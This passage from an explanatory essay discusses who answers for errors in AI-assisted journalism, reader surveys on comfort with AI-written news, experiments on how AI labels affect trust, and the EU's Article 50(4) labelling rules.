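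Some reviewers who get the blame are not crumple zones, because they had enough control for the criticism to be fair. The New York Times bureau chief who published an AI summary as a quotation from Pierre Poilievre knew where the words came from and could have looked for the speech. Marco Buscaglia could have searched for the books on his reading list, although the Sun-Times and its supplier also failed to check.

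The unchecked reading list shows why editors have good reason to want one person to answer for each text. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that accountability requires identifiable people, and that it becomes harder to assign when editorial judgement shifts from journalists to software and its suppliers. James Fletcher of the BBC told the Reuters Institute that thousands of people at the BBC make risky editorial decisions every day, usually alone and usually correctly. They can ask a central team for help, and he wants decisions about AI to work the same way.

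Fletcher's model works if the person can get help and has time to ask for it. The crumple-zone argument is an objection to giving someone responsibility without that help and time, so it doesn't contradict the case for naming a person. Before blaming a reviewer, an organisation should ask whether she had the source, enough time to compare it with the draft and permission to reject the draft. If she didn't, the manager who arranged the work should answer for the error. The EU rule partly reflects this by placing legal responsibility on whoever is responsible for the publication, which may be the company, but it doesn't stop the company from disciplining the reviewer afterwards.

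### How readers judge AI with oversight

Readers are only slightly more comfortable with AI-written news if a person oversees it. In mid-2025, Felix Simon and colleagues at the University of Oxford surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how comfortable people were with news produced in different ways.

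| How the news is made | Comfortable, percent |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12 |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21 |
| Mostly by a human journalist, with some help from AI | 43 |
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62 |

The share of respondents who were comfortable with AI-written news rose by 9 percentage points when human oversight was added, and by another 22 when a journalist did most of the work. Most respondents therefore didn't regard a check at the end as a substitute for a journalist. But "some human oversight" is vague and could describe either Bergens Tidende's two careful readers or an editor who glances at a headline. People might answer differently if the question said that the reporter had compared every fact with her notes. The survey also measured comfort, not whether people believed a particular article.

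Only a third of respondents thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. A promise of review may do little to reassure readers who don't expect newsrooms to keep it.

AI labels can make readers more suspicious of accurate news. In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi asked 4,976 people in the United States and Britain to rate headlines. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third of that of labelling a headline "false". It arose mainly because participants assumed that AI had written everything without supervision.

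Under Article 50(4), that assumption would often be correct. A publisher that has reviewed an AI-written article can leave the label off, so the articles that do carry one are mostly those that nobody reviewed properly. According to the European Commission's Code, the label is meant to indicate a text's artificial origin, not how trustworthy it is. In practice it will indicate something about both, unless many publishers also label the articles they have reviewed.

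Publishers have little reason to label AI-written articles that an editor has checked if a label loses them readers' trust, and some Norwegian newspapers have already dropped their labels. A reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the article, an editor checked an AI draft, or the publisher broke the labeling rule.

The Code does make the remaining labels easier to see. Readers must be able to recognise a label without clicking on anything, so CNET's old practice of revealing AI's role when readers hovered over the byline would not comply. In tests across several EU countries, icons with an explanatory word worked better than those without one. The optional EU icons therefore include versions with the words "AI generated" and "AI modified", but none of them shows whether anyone checked the text.

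In an experiment with American readers, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that labelling articles as AI-generated reduced trust, even though readers didn't judge the articles to be less accurate or fair. Listing the sources used to generate the article largely removed this effect. That is encouraging for newsrooms, because reviewers need the same list to check the draft. But readers may trust an article more because it lists its sources, even if neither they nor the reviewer has opened any of them.
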